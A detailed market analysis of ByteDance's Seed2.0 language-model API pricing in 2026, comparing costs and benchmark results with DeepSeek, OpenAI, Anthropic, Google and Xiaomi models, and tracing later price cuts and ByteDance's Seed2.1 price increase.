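DeepSeek's prices in February were very probably $0.28 for input and $0.42 for output. The price tracker *Tarifs publics des API LLM* recorded those rates from DeepSeek's own documentation on 21 March 2026, and they match the rates DeepSeek set for V3.2-Exp the previous September. The next table uses DeepSeek's yuan prices to avoid currency conversion, with the ¥0.2 price for cache hits that Pandaily reported at the time of the cut.

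| Model, prompts up to 32,000 tokens | Input | Output | Cache hit | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | ¥2 | ¥3 | ¥0.2 | ¥2.25 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | ¥3.2 | ¥16 | ¥0.64 | ¥6.40 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | ¥0.6 | ¥3.6 | ¥0.12 | ¥1.35 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | ¥0.2 | ¥2 | ¥0.04 | ¥0.65 |

Pro's rates were all higher than DeepSeek's, and its output rate was more than five times as high. Mini's rates were all lower than DeepSeek's.

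Lite was 70% cheaper than DeepSeek for input but 20% more expensive for output. The two models cost the same when a request had about 2.3 output tokens for each input token, and Lite was cheaper below that ratio, where most work falls. Lite's blended price was 40% lower than DeepSeek's, and with the agent-like mix it was 33% lower. DeepSeek was cheaper for short questions that needed a lot of reasoning. A 500-token question with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost ¥0.0147 with Lite and ¥0.0130 with DeepSeek.

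Lite's price advantage also shrank as prompts got longer, because DeepSeek charged the same price at all lengths. For prompts between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, Lite's blended price was about ¥2.03, only 10% below DeepSeek's.

Lite was also about 95% cheaper than GPT-5.2, so both Gulf News claims would have been true of Lite, at least for most work. But the article describes Pro as the version that competes with GPT-5.2, and Pro cost nearly three times as much as DeepSeek.

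### A price rise or a price cut

ByteDance raised the price of its best model, Pro, though reports about a cheap new model can give the opposite impression. Pro's input price was four times that of Doubao 1.8 in all three length bands, and its output price was between 1.5 and 2 times as high. Pro's blended price of ¥6.4 was close to the ¥7 that ByteDance had charged for its reasoning model Doubao 1.5, before it cut the price to ¥2.6 with Doubao 1.6.

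ByteDance intended a different model to replace Doubao 1.8. 心月 described Doubao 1.8 as the main model of the previous generation and reported that Lite performed better overall, with input costing only ¥0.6. If Lite was the successor, the price fell by almost half. The table compares blended prices.

| Prompt length | Doubao 1.8 | Seed2.0 Lite | Seed2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 | ¥2.60 | ¥1.35 | ¥6.40 |
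| 32,000 to 128,000 | ¥4.90 | ¥2.03 | ¥9.60 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | ¥7.80 | ¥4.05 | ¥19.20 |

Some evidence supports this reading. Users of the Doubao app had to choose "Expert" mode to talk to Pro, so ByteDance did not treat it as the everyday model there. *豆包 API* likewise recommends Lite as the default for most business traffic and Pro for the difficult steps. The guide still lists Doubao 1.8 at its old price, which suggests the launch did not force existing customers to pay more.

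A company using a billion tokens a month in short prompts, at the usual blend, would have paid ¥2,600 for Doubao 1.8, ¥1,350 for Lite or ¥6,400 for Pro. The claim that Lite was better overall than Doubao 1.8 came with the launch, so whether Lite was a full replacement depends on the company's own tasks.

Lite cost more than Doubao 1.8 for some customers who needed only short answers. Doubao 1.8 had a special output price of ¥2 for answers of up to 200 tokens to short prompts, while Lite's output price was ¥3.6. Lite's lower input price made up for this only when the prompt was more than eight times as long as the answer. A company labelling 1,000-token customer reviews with a few words each would still have saved money with Lite, but a company that wanted 200-token replies to 500-token messages would have paid 27.5% more. Mini's output price was also ¥2 and its input price was a quarter of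 Doubao 1.8's, so it was the cheapest of the three for customers who found its quality good enough.

In February, ByteDance replaced its one main model with a wider range. Doubao 1.8 had been both its best model and its ordinary one, at one set of prices. Afterwards, the best model cost 4.7 times as much as the ordinary one at the usual blend. American companies already priced their models this way. GPT-5.2, for example, cost seven times as much as GPT-5 mini.

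No single Seed2.0 model offered both of the advantages ByteDance claimed at launch. ByteDance based its comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Seed2.0 Pro's abilities, but only Lite and Mini cost less than ByteDance's earlier models.

### Why agents, and why February

ByteDance said it stressed price because agents use a lot of tokens. In a statement Baptista quoted, the company said its cost advantage would become "even more crucial" as complex tasks involve large-scale inference and many steps. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* similarly argues that API costs can limit how much businesses use models they build into their daily work.

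Suppose an agent uses two million tokens on one job, in the same agent-like mix as before. If every prompt stays under 32,000 tokens, the job costs about $0.78 with Pro and $7.70 with Opus 4.5. Saving almost $7 per job matters a great deal to a company that runs thousands of them, whereas the difference on a single chat question is a cent or two.

But agents also tend to build up long prompts. If all the prompts fell into the middle band, the job would cost $1.17 with Pro, and the saving against Opus 4.5 would drop from 90% to 85%. In the longest band, the job would cost $2.34 and the saving would be 70%. ByteDance's representative price gives only 10% of the weight to prompts above 32,000 tokens. That weighting suits document processing and short exchanges better than the long agent tasks the company was advertising.

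ByteDance's argument covers why customers would want a low price, but not how the company could afford to offer one. The launch post mentions lower inference costs, but its next sentence is about token prices, and it gives no figure for what a token cost ByteDance to produce.

ByteDance released Seed2.0 on a Saturday, the day before the Lunar New Year holiday began. DeepSeek's sudden fame over the same holiday a year earlier had surprised both ByteDance and Alibaba, and in February 2026 the industry was expecting another DeepSeek model. Baptista judged that ByteDance had probably timed the release to prevent a repeat.

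Companies also competed for chat app users during the holiday. Alibaba began a ¥3 billion coupon campaign on 6 February for food and drinks bought through its Qwen app, and the app's daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million. Tencent committed ¥1 billion to incentives for its Yuanbao app, according to Gulf News. ByteDance sponsored the Spring Festival Gala, the holiday's main television show, and gave away cash and 100,000 gifts.

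This contest explains the timing of the launch much better than it explains the price list. The coupons and gifts were for chat app users, while the API prices were for developers and businesses. Pro's price also does not look like an attempt to undercut DeepSeek in advance, since DeepSeek's existing model was already far cheaper. Lite and Mini fit that purpose better, because they gave ByteDance something to offer customers who cared mainly about price, whatever DeepSeek released next.

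## What Seed2.0's price bought, and who outside China could buy it

In ByteDance's own tests at launch, Seed2.0 Pro came close to the leading American models. It was strongest on images and mathematics, and weakest on large programming jobs and factual accuracy. The table shows selected scores from the *Seed2.0 Model Card*; higher scores are better.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed2.0 Pro |
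|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in Python projects | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doing computer tasks through a command line | 62.4 | 60.2 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| SWE-Evo | Making larger changes to existing software | 12.5 | 27.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole software project from a description | 49.3 | 43.2 | 34.2 | 27.9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Answering olympiad-level mathematics problems | 86.6 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
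| MathVision | Solving mathematics problems that include pictures | 86.8 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 77.9 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 77.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recalling facts without looking them up | 36.8 | 48.6 | 72.1 | 36.0 |
| FactScore | Writing text whose facts a source supports | 91.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 71.2 |
| MRCR v2 | Finding particular passages in a long conversation | 89.4 | 56.2 | 79.7 | 54.0 |

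SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so Pro solved about 22 fewer than Opus 4.5. Chance could explain part of a gap that small. But Opus 4.5 beat Pro on 11 of the card's 12 tests of coding agents, and Pro won the other, a spreadsheet test, by half a point. Pro beat Opus 4.5 on all three of the card's tests of self-contained programming problems.

Pro beat every American model with a listed score on about three fifths of the card's 52 image tests. Its lead in mathematics was less consistent. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on AIME 2025, a competition for American school students, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on one of the hardest sets of problems.

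ByteDance ran these tests itself, but it was fairly generous to its rivals. On agent tests, it used the higher of the rival's published score and its own measurement. It therefore listed GPT-5.2 at 77.9 on BrowseComp, although it measured 65.3 under matched settings. ByteDance dropped three Terminal-Bench tasks and ran the rest in its own agent software, so those scores may not be comparable with results published elsewhere.

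### The weaknesses ByteDance reported

The card acknowledges "considerable gaps" with Claude in coding, for example on SWE-Evo and NL2Repo. Yet a later passage cites "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo", where Pro scored lowest of the five large models compared.

ByteDance also acknowledged that Seed2.0 Pro trailed Gemini in long-tail knowledge, or facts that rarely appear in training data. Gemini 3 Pro scored twice as high as Seed2.0 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher than Seed2.0 Pro, so this was mainly a reason to choose Gemini over either model.

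Hallucination, or false output presented as fact, was a bigger problem. On FactScore, about 29% of Pro's factual statements lacked support, compared with 7 to 9% for the three American models. The card describes Pro's resistance to hallucination as "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with a rate three to four times that of the American models. The Decoder reported this weakness at launch alongside the low prices.

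Pro also did poorly at finding passages in long texts. According to the card, such gaps have little effect on users, but they could matter to customers with long documents. Pro led on several tests of long documents with images, though, so it may have handled scanned reports better than long plain-text transcripts.

### Independent results

According to ByteDance, its Seed model was sixth for text and third for images on 16 February 2026 in the rankings of Chatbot Arena, an external site where people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters may not notice unsupported claims in an answer.

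Artificial Analysis's results for Lite were weaker. Price Per Token's *Seed 2.0 Lite API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed an intelligence score of 36.3 and a coding score of 21.4 in March. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 51, Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests.

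Lite's score may understate the model's ability. The same page gives Lite 65.6 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while ByteDance reported 85.1 on the test's hardest subset. The gap of almost 20 points suggests that the two runs used different settings, perhaps with less reasoning in the lower-scoring one. Price Per Token does not report how many tokens Lite used or how much the test run cost.

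Many price guides also list high scores for Pro. Puter's *Seed 2.0 Pro*, for example, gives 76.5% on SWE-bench Verified and attributes the score to ByteDance. Such pages repeat the company's results without confirming them.

### What one task costs

Suppose a programming task uses 30,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At the February price for short prompts, converted to dollars, the token costs are:

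Seed2.0 Pro: 0.03 × $0.46 + 0.01 × $2.32 = $0.037

Opus 4.5: 0.03 × $5 + 0.01 × $25 = $0.40

Pro saves about 36 cents per task, but it may fail more often. Suppose each model succeeds at its SWE-bench Verified rate, so that Pro fails 23.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 fails 19.1% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer L dollars, the two models cost the same when

$0.037 + 0.235L = $0.40 + 0.191L

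which gives L = $8.25. Pro is cheaper if a failure costs less than that, and Opus 4.5 is cheaper if it costs more. For a programmer paid $50 an hour, $8.25 is about ten minutes' work.

These success rates are illustrative, because a company's tasks may be much easier or harder than the bugs in SWE-bench. If the real difference were 2 points, the break-even cost would rise to about $18. With the SWE-Evo scores as success rates, it would fall to about $2, so Opus 4.5 would be the better choice for much of that harder work.

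The answer also depends on which American model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 would cost about 19 cents for the same tokens, and the break-even cost of a failure would be about $4.40. Gemini 3 Pro would cost 18 cents, and it scored slightly lower than Seed2.0 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, so Seed2.0 Pro would be cheaper whatever a failure cost.

Some buyers retry until the model succeeds, and they have to check each attempt. If the attempts are independent and each check costs R dollars, the average cost of a success is the token cost per attempt plus R, all divided by the success rate. By this measure, Pro is cheaper than Opus 4.5 if a check costs less than about $6.27. Automatic tests usually cost far less than that, but a careful human review can easily cost more.

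These figures assume that the models use the same number of tokens. If Pro needed five times as many, the break-even cost of a failure would fall from $8.25 to about $4.90. At nearly eleven times as many, Pro would lose its price advantage even if failures cost nothing. That would happen at a lower multiple if the extra tokens pushed its prompts into a higher length band.

Long reasoning could use up some of the saving. Owen (2026), in *Doubao Seed 2.0 API Guide*, warns that a long chain of reasoning on a hard problem can easily cost more than $0.50 in output. At his quoted price of $3.36 per million tokens, $0.50 buys about 150,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that Pro can generate in one response. A single answer could hardly cost that much, but an agent working through many steps could.

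### Registering from abroad

Developers outside China could not easily use Volcano Engine. Owen says it required a Chinese phone number, mainland identity verification and payment in yuan through Alipay or WeChat Pay. His guide promotes Ofox, a reseller that benefits if direct access looks difficult. However, JadeGate, a model directory, also lists the phone and identity requirements.

The identity check exists because of Chinese law. SiliconFlow, another Chinese seller of model access, says the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to ask users for their real identity, and customers who refuse cannot add money to their accounts. Alibaba Cloud's *Who is required to complete real-name registration* describes a similar legal requirement for its mainland services.

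ByteDance offered Seed2.0 to foreign customers through BytePlus, its international cloud business, but released the models there gradually. VePrompts' *Seed-2.0-Mini API Pricing* dates Mini's release to 26 February 2026, and Price Per Token dates Lite's to 10 March. According to Puter, BytePlus's version of Pro is a build from 28 March, six weeks after the Chinese launch.

BytePlus introduced Pro under the name Dola Seed 2.0 Pro. Kilo announced in *Dola Seed 2.0 Pro is Here* that users of its coding tools could try the model free for a limited time. Foreign developers could therefore buy all three general-purpose versions by spring, though not at Chinese prices.

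### Prices at home and abroad

The next table compares February prices in China, converted at ¥6.9 to the dollar, with the BytePlus prices in LLM Gateway's *ByteDance API*. Each pair gives the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

| Version and prompt length | China | BytePlus | BytePlus compared with China, usual blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, up to 32,000 | $0.46, $2.32 | $0.50, $3.00 | 21% more |
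| Pro, 32,000 to 128,000 | $0.70, $3.48 | $0.50, $3.00 | 19% less |
| Pro, above 131,000 | $1.39, $6.96 | $1.00, $6.00 | 19% less |
| Lite, up to 32,000 | $0.09, $0.52 | $0.25, $2.00 | 3.5 times as much |
| Lite, 32,000 to 128,000 | $0.13, $0.78 | $0.25, $2.00 | 2.3 times as much |
| Lite, above 131,000 | $0.26, $1.57 | $0.50, $4.00 | 2.3 times as much |
| Mini, up to 32,000 | $0.03, $0.29 | $0.10, $0.40 | 1.9 times as much |
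| Mini, 32,000 to 128,000 | $0.06, $0.58 | $0.10, $0.40 | 7% less |
| Mini, above 131,000 | $0.12, $1.16 | $0.20, $0.80 | 7% less |

Owen's figure for BytePlus prices, about 1.7 times the mainland price, is too high for Pro and too low for Lite. BytePlus has only two length bands, and the price doubles at about 131,000 tokens, so foreign customers avoided the increase that Chinese customers paid at 32,000. The 150,000-token contract in the earlier example would cost 18 cents with Pro on BytePlus, compared with 24 cents in China and 33 cents with GPT-5.2.

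Lite was the model that lost most of its appeal abroad. LLM Rankings' *Seed-2.0-Lite* lists the same $0.25 and $2.00 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account. OpenAI charged those prices for GPT-5 mini, so foreign buyers got none of the 72% discount that Lite offered in China.

Pro's overseas price of $0.50 and $3.00 also matched that of an American model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. ByteDance may have based its foreign prices on those of small American models. But it may have just kept its existing price for Lite, since BytePlus also charged $0.25 and $2.00 for Doubao 1.6 and 1.8.

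Gemini 3 Flash cost the same per token as Seed2.0 Pro, so the choice between them depended on quality. By ByteDance's own figures, Flash scored higher than Pro on SWE-bench Verified (78.0) and Terminal-Bench (60.0), and much higher on FactScore (92.0). Pro had a large advantage on BrowseComp, with 77.3 to Flash's 41.5. A foreign company building a research assistant could have had good reason to pay for Pro, but one building a coding assistant could get higher scores from Google.

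Lite compared more favorably with GPT-5 mini. It scored 73.5 on SWE-bench Verified to GPT-5 mini's 67.9, and led by 24 points on BrowseComp. But it scored only 62.4 on FactScore, where GPT-5 mini scored 96.1, so Lite was a risky choice for writing that nobody would check.

### Resellers

Buyers could avoid both Volcano Engine's registration rules and BytePlus's prices by going through a reseller. ModelCompare's *Seed 2.0 Pro* recommends ZenMux, whose rates of about $0.45 and $2.24 nearly match the Chinese price for short prompts.

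Ofox charged $0.67 and $3.36 for Pro, which Owen says includes a modest markup. Those prices match Volcano Engine's rates for prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, converted at about ¥7.1 to the dollar. Ofox's Lite and Mini prices also match the rates for that range. A customer with short prompts would therefore pay about 50% more than the Chinese rate. Ofox's Lite prices, $0.13 and $0.76, were much lower than BytePlus's, but its Pro prices were higher.

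DeepInfra's *Seed-2.0-pro* lists the model as a partner offering at BytePlus's price for shorter prompts, with cache hits at $0.10. Because Seed2.0's weights were closed, these companies mainly offered easier registration and payment.

### Data, security and procurement

A company that was happy with the price still had to decide whether it could send its data to ByteDance. According to Opper's *BytePlus*, the models run in Malaysia, and some are also available from Ireland. An access key works in only one region, according to TanStack's *BytePlus*, a guide for programmers.

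Neither guide lists an American location, and Owen says there was no option to keep data in the United States. A company that had to keep its data there could not use Seed2.0 at any price. It could have considered Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese supplier, which offers a mode that processes data only within the United States.

Security reviewers would also want to know how long ByteDance kept the data, and the resellers give different answers. LLM Gateway lists 24 hours. Opper says that BytePlus can keep prompts and answers for up to 180 days to monitor abuse, stores them in Malaysia and lets people view samples. Both say that BytePlus does not train models on the data. LLM Gateway also lists a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of security controls that many corporate buyers ask for.

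A hospital or bank could reasonably object to human access to its data and six months of storage. But these terms do not prove that many customers rejected Seed2.0 because of security reviews, and American suppliers also keep some data to detect abuse.

Procurement bans affected a narrower group and did not apply to most private companies. The No TikTok on Government Devices Act of 2022 covers TikTok and any successor application or service from ByteDance, and a 2023 procurement rule extended the ban to equipment that contractors use for federal work. The law does not clearly cover Seed2.0, because a language model is not obviously a successor to a video app, but a cautious contractor might still avoid ByteDance.

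American customers also had some reason to worry about continued access. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* reported that BytePlus excluded the United States when it sold ByteDance's video model, Seedance 2.0, in more than 100 countries. The exclusion followed copyright disputes with Hollywood studios, which are much less of a problem for a model that writes text.

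### Closed weights

Many of these objections would have mattered less if ByteDance had released Seed2.0's weights. A company could then have run the model on its own machines, kept its data there and decided for itself when to change versions. Cautious buyers could already do this with DeepSeek's open-weight models.

Because Seed2.0 was a closed model, ByteDance decided how long each version stayed available. The model directory entry *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* lists Pro's scheduled retirement date as 24 November 2026, just over nine months after its release. A business that had spent months testing Pro would soon have to test its replacement.

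Even a new build of the same model could require changes to a customer's software. TanStack found that BytePlus's February build of Lite could return answers in a format set by the programmer, while the April build rejected such requests. It also found that BytePlus's published feature tables were wrong in places and that BytePlus retired old versions aggressively. For a customer spending $100 a month on tokens, a day of a programmer's time to fix such a problem could cost more than several months of savings.

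## February to June 2026: rivals cut prices and ByteDance raises its own

In the four months after Seed2.0 came out, some Chinese companies cut their prices and others raised them. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi made deep cuts in April and May. Zhipu raised its prices, and ByteDance did the same in June, when it launched its next flagship at nearly twice the price of Seed2.0 Pro.

| Date | Days from Seed2.0 | Change |
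|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 2 before | Zhipu raises subscription and overseas API prices |
| 16 February | 2 after | Alibaba releases Qwen3.5 |
| 8 April | 53 after | Zhipu raises prices again |
| 24 April | 69 after | DeepSeek releases V4 |
| 26 April | 71 after | DeepSeek cuts V4's prices |
| Mid-May | About 90 after | Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud raise AI prices |
| 22 May | 97 after | DeepSeek makes its V4-Pro discount permanent |
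| 27 May | 102 after | Xiaomi cuts MiMo-V2.5 prices by up to 99% |
| June | More than 100 after | Tencent Cloud cuts hosted DeepSeek V4 by up to 97.5% |
| 23 June | 129 after | ByteDance releases Seed2.1 at higher prices |

### Zhipu and Alibaba

Zhipu raised prices in February, two days before Seed2.0 appeared. Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that new subscribers to Zhipu's programming service would pay at least 30% more. Existing subscribers kept their old rates. Overseas API fees rose by 67 to 100% with the new GLM-5 model, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China’s LLM Price Jump* (2026).

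Hugging Face's *GLM-5* lists the resulting API price as $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, and calls it "quite pricey" compared with other Chinese models. The blended price was $1.55, while Seed2.0 Pro's was $1.13 when BytePlus began selling it abroad.

Zhipu said its users were multiplying and it was adding computing power to serve them. A company in that position has little reason to match a cheaper rival's prices, because it can't easily serve the customers it would win. Zhipu raised prices again on 8 April, by 8 to 17% for GLM-5.1, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun*.

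Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February and said it cost 60% less to use than the previous version. In mid-May, however, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud raised AI-related prices, according to SuanNi in *Xiaomi Slashes Token Prices by Up to 99%*. Zhang, in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, reports that price increases at Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese clouds reached 463%.

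### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April in two versions, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, compared Pro's output price of $3.48 per million tokens with $30 for OpenAI, $25 for Anthropic and $4 for Moonshot's Kimi.

V4-Pro was expensive by Chinese standards at launch. *DeepSeek API Announces Permanent Price Cut* (Rocky, 2026) gives its first prices as ¥12 for input, ¥24 for output and ¥1 for cache hits. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had cost ¥2, ¥3 and ¥0.2. V4-Pro's blended price was ¥15, more than twice the ¥6.40 for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro with short prompts. Flash cost ¥1 for input and ¥2 for output, and its blended price of ¥1.25 was just under Seed2.0 Lite's ¥1.35.

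DeepSeek kept V4-Pro at its launch price for only two days. It cut the cache-hit price of all its models to a tenth and then took 75% off every V4-Pro rate. The 75% discount was a promotion due to end on 5 May, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). DeepSeek extended the offer to 31 May. On 22 May it announced that the discounted prices would become standard, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026).

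V4-Pro now cost ¥3 for input, ¥6 for output and ¥0.025 for cache hits. Its blended price was ¥3.75, 41% less than Seed2.0 Pro's. Architects' Tech Alliance's *DeepSeek Slashes Prices Permanently, Cutting Model Costs to Near‑Zero* describes the reductions as "up to 97.5%", but only the price of cache hits fell that much, because both the 75% cut and the 90% cut applied to it. The prices of fresh input and output each fell by 75%.

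Analysts cited by Zhang attributed the lower prices to V4's design. With a million tokens of text, V4 needed 27% of the computing power and 10% of the cache memory that the previous model used. That helps explain how DeepSeek could afford the lower prices, but not why it cut them two days after launch, since the design hadn't changed. DeepSeek had told customers to expect a cheaper V4-Pro later in the year, once Huawei was producing more of its Ascend 950 chips, but the discount came much sooner.

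Several reports confused V4-Pro's separate prices for cached input, fresh input and output. The Next Web gave $0.145 as the full input price, but that was the original price for cache hits. Fresh input cost $1.74, twelve times as much. The 97% in The Star's *China’s DeepSeek prices new V4 AI model at 97% below OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* (2026) fits V4-Pro's output price during the promotion, $0.87 against GPT-5.5's $30. The discounted input price was 91% below GPT-5.5's. At its launch prices, V4-Pro had been 65% cheaper than GPT-5.5 for input and 88% cheaper for output.

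*DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) reports that on 5 August some comparison sites still listed V4-Pro at its launch price, four times the current price on DeepSeek's own page. DeepSeek raised its prices later that month.

### What Xiaomi's 99% refers to

Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models on 27 May, five days after DeepSeek's announcement. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) advertised reductions of up to 99% and ended the surcharge for long prompts. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, said the new prices exactly matched V4-Pro's, SuanNi reports.

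The old prices are harder to establish. Apidog, which makes tools for developers, lists $1 for input, $3 for output and $0.20 for cache hits as the new rates. They can't be the new rates if Lei was right, and are probably what the Pro version used to cost for prompts of up to 256,000 tokens. For the ordinary MiMo-V2.5, the comparison site modelcompare.dev lists $0.14 and $0.28 from Xiaomi itself but $0.40 and $2.00 from OpenRouter and other resellers. The higher pair is probably the old price.

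The table sets these cuts beside DeepSeek's, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Billing line | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cache hit | $0.145 | $0.0036 | 97.5% |
| | Input | $1.74 | $0.435 | 75% |
| | Output | $3.48 | $0.87 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Cache hit | $0.028 | $0.0028 | 90% |
| | Input | $0.14 | $0.14 | None |
| | Output | $0.28 | $0.28 | None |
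| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, up to 256,000 tokens | Cache hit | $0.20 | $0.0036 | 98% |
| | Input | $1.00 | $0.435 | 57% |
| | Output | $3.00 | $0.87 | 71% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Input | $0.40 | $0.14 | 65% |
| | Output | $2.00 | $0.28 | 86% |

None of Xiaomi's price cuts in the table reaches 99%. The headline figure most likely describes cached text in prompts above 256,000 tokens, which used to carry a surcharge. If the surcharge doubled the price of cache hits to $0.40, that price fell by 99.1%.

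A typical customer saved less. In the agent-like 7:2:1 mix, the average price of MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell 72%, from $0.64 to about $0.18 per million tokens. Output and fresh input made up nearly all of the new bill.

Xiaomi credited its engineers for its price cuts. According to 环球网's *最高降价99%背后*, 60 of the 70 layers in MiMo-V2.5-Pro use only a short window of nearby text, and the other 10 use all of it. Only those 10 layers need to store data for the whole of a long prompt, so the stored data takes up about a seventh of the usual space. Xiaomi also began keeping this data in spare memory and on disks in machines it already had.

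These savings apply mainly to cached text, where Xiaomi cut its prices most. But a sevenfold saving accounts for a cut of about 86%, and Xiaomi cut its cache price by at least 98%. Its new prices also match DeepSeek's exactly, which would be strange if Xiaomi had based them only on its own costs.

In the week after the price cut, OpenRouter customers ran 1.7 trillion tokens through MiMo-V2.5, more than ten times as many as the week before, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026).

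### Tencent Cloud

Tencent Cloud had offered DeepSeek V4 at DeepSeek's own prices from the day of its release, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent Cloud TokenHub has launched DeepSeek-V4*. Its cut of up to 97.5%, which Zhou dates to June, equals the total fall in DeepSeek's cache-hit price since April. Tencent Cloud was therefore probably matching DeepSeek's earlier cuts, with 75% off V4-Pro's fresh input and output. If so, it had kept charging the launch prices for more than a month after DeepSeek dropped them, and customers could have saved most of their bill by buying directly from DeepSeek.

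Tencent Cloud made smaller cuts to other models that month. From 12 June it charged 67% less for input and 56% less for output on Hy-MT2-Pro, and on 15 June it halved all three rates for MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, according to 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026).

### The American flagships

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week as DeepSeek V4, at $5 for input and $30 for output. Its blended price of $11.25 was more than double that of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship when Seed2.0 came out.

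In late April, Anthropic still charged $25 per million output tokens for its Opus models, as it had since November. It then introduced a higher-tier model, Fable 5, at $50. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same price as Gemini 3 Pro, which was $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

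None of these flagships became cheaper between February and June, or soon afterwards. Fable 5's output price was still $50 in mid-August, according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026), and OpenAI's September price list still had GPT-5.5 at its launch price. OpenAI made its first large cuts of the summer on 31 July, to GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, as 爱范儿's *实测 DeepSeek V4 正式版* (2026) reported.

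### Seed2.1

ByteDance released Seed2.1 on 23 June in Pro and Turbo versions. A third version, Evolving, gives customers two to four updates a month without requiring them to change their software. The table compares the new prices per million tokens with those of Seed2.0 Pro. Turbo's cache-hit price is an estimate, set at half of Pro's because Turbo's other prices are half of Pro's.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache hit | Blended |
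|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro, up to 32,000 tokens | ¥3.2 | ¥16 | ¥0.64 | ¥6.40 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | ¥6 | ¥30 | ¥1.2 | ¥12 |
| Seed2.1 Turbo | ¥3 | ¥15 | ¥0.6 | ¥6 |

Pro's rates all rose by 87.5%. At the exchange rate Caixin used in May, the new rates were about $0.88 for input and $4.40 for output. The price of ByteDance's top model at the usual blend rose more than fourfold in six months, from ¥2.60 in December 2025.

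The increase was smaller for customers with long prompts, and some of them may have paid less. Neither *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* (张) nor *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (DoNews, 2026) mentions separate Seed2.1 prices for different prompt lengths. If one price applied to all prompts, Seed2.1 Pro cost 25% more than Seed2.0 Pro for prompts between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 37.5% less for longer ones.

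Turbo took Seed2.0 Pro's place on the price list, at 6% less. 张 describes it as close to the new Pro in ability. Customers who were satisfied with Seed2.0 Pro could therefore pay slightly less for a newer model, provided Turbo did their own work just as well.

Customers could also keep using Seed2.0. Shortly before Seed2.1 came out, token-plan.pages.dev, a site that tracks Chinese model prices, still listed Seed2.0 Pro, Lite and Mini at their February rates, and Seed2.0 Pro was not scheduled to retire for another five months.

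ByteDance reported that the higher-priced Seed2.1 Pro was better at programming than Seed2.0 Pro. In its tests, Seed2.1 Pro roughly equalled Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench and beat GPT-5.5 on NL2Repo-Bench, where Seed2.0 Pro had trailed badly. In a trial, more than 60% of developers preferred Seed2.1 Pro's work to that of Opus 4.6.

### How ¥6 and ¥30 became ¥1.96

ByteDance said that Seed2.1 Pro's combined cost in coding and agent work was only ¥1.96 per million tokens. That is less than a third of the price of fresh input, so most of the tokens must be cache hits. A mix of 89% cache hits, 10% new input and 1% output gives almost exactly this figure:

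0.89 × ¥1.2 + 0.10 × ¥6 + 0.01 × ¥30 = ¥1.97

Other mixes of tokens would also average ¥1.96, but output can't be more than about 2.6% of the total, because a larger share would push the average higher even if all the input were cached.

Coding agents can come close to ByteDance's figure. At Seed2.1 Pro's prices, the mix of tokens in Smékal's heavily cached Kimi K3 runs would cost about ¥2.15 per million. The figure is therefore reasonable for an agent that resends the same files at every step, but far from what other customers would pay.

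The next table shows the average price per million tokens for several mixes. Seed2.0 Pro's figures are for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's figures use its prices after the May announcement.

| Cache hits | New input | Output | Seed2.1 Pro | Seed2.0 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10% | 1% | ¥1.97 | ¥1.05 | ¥0.38 |
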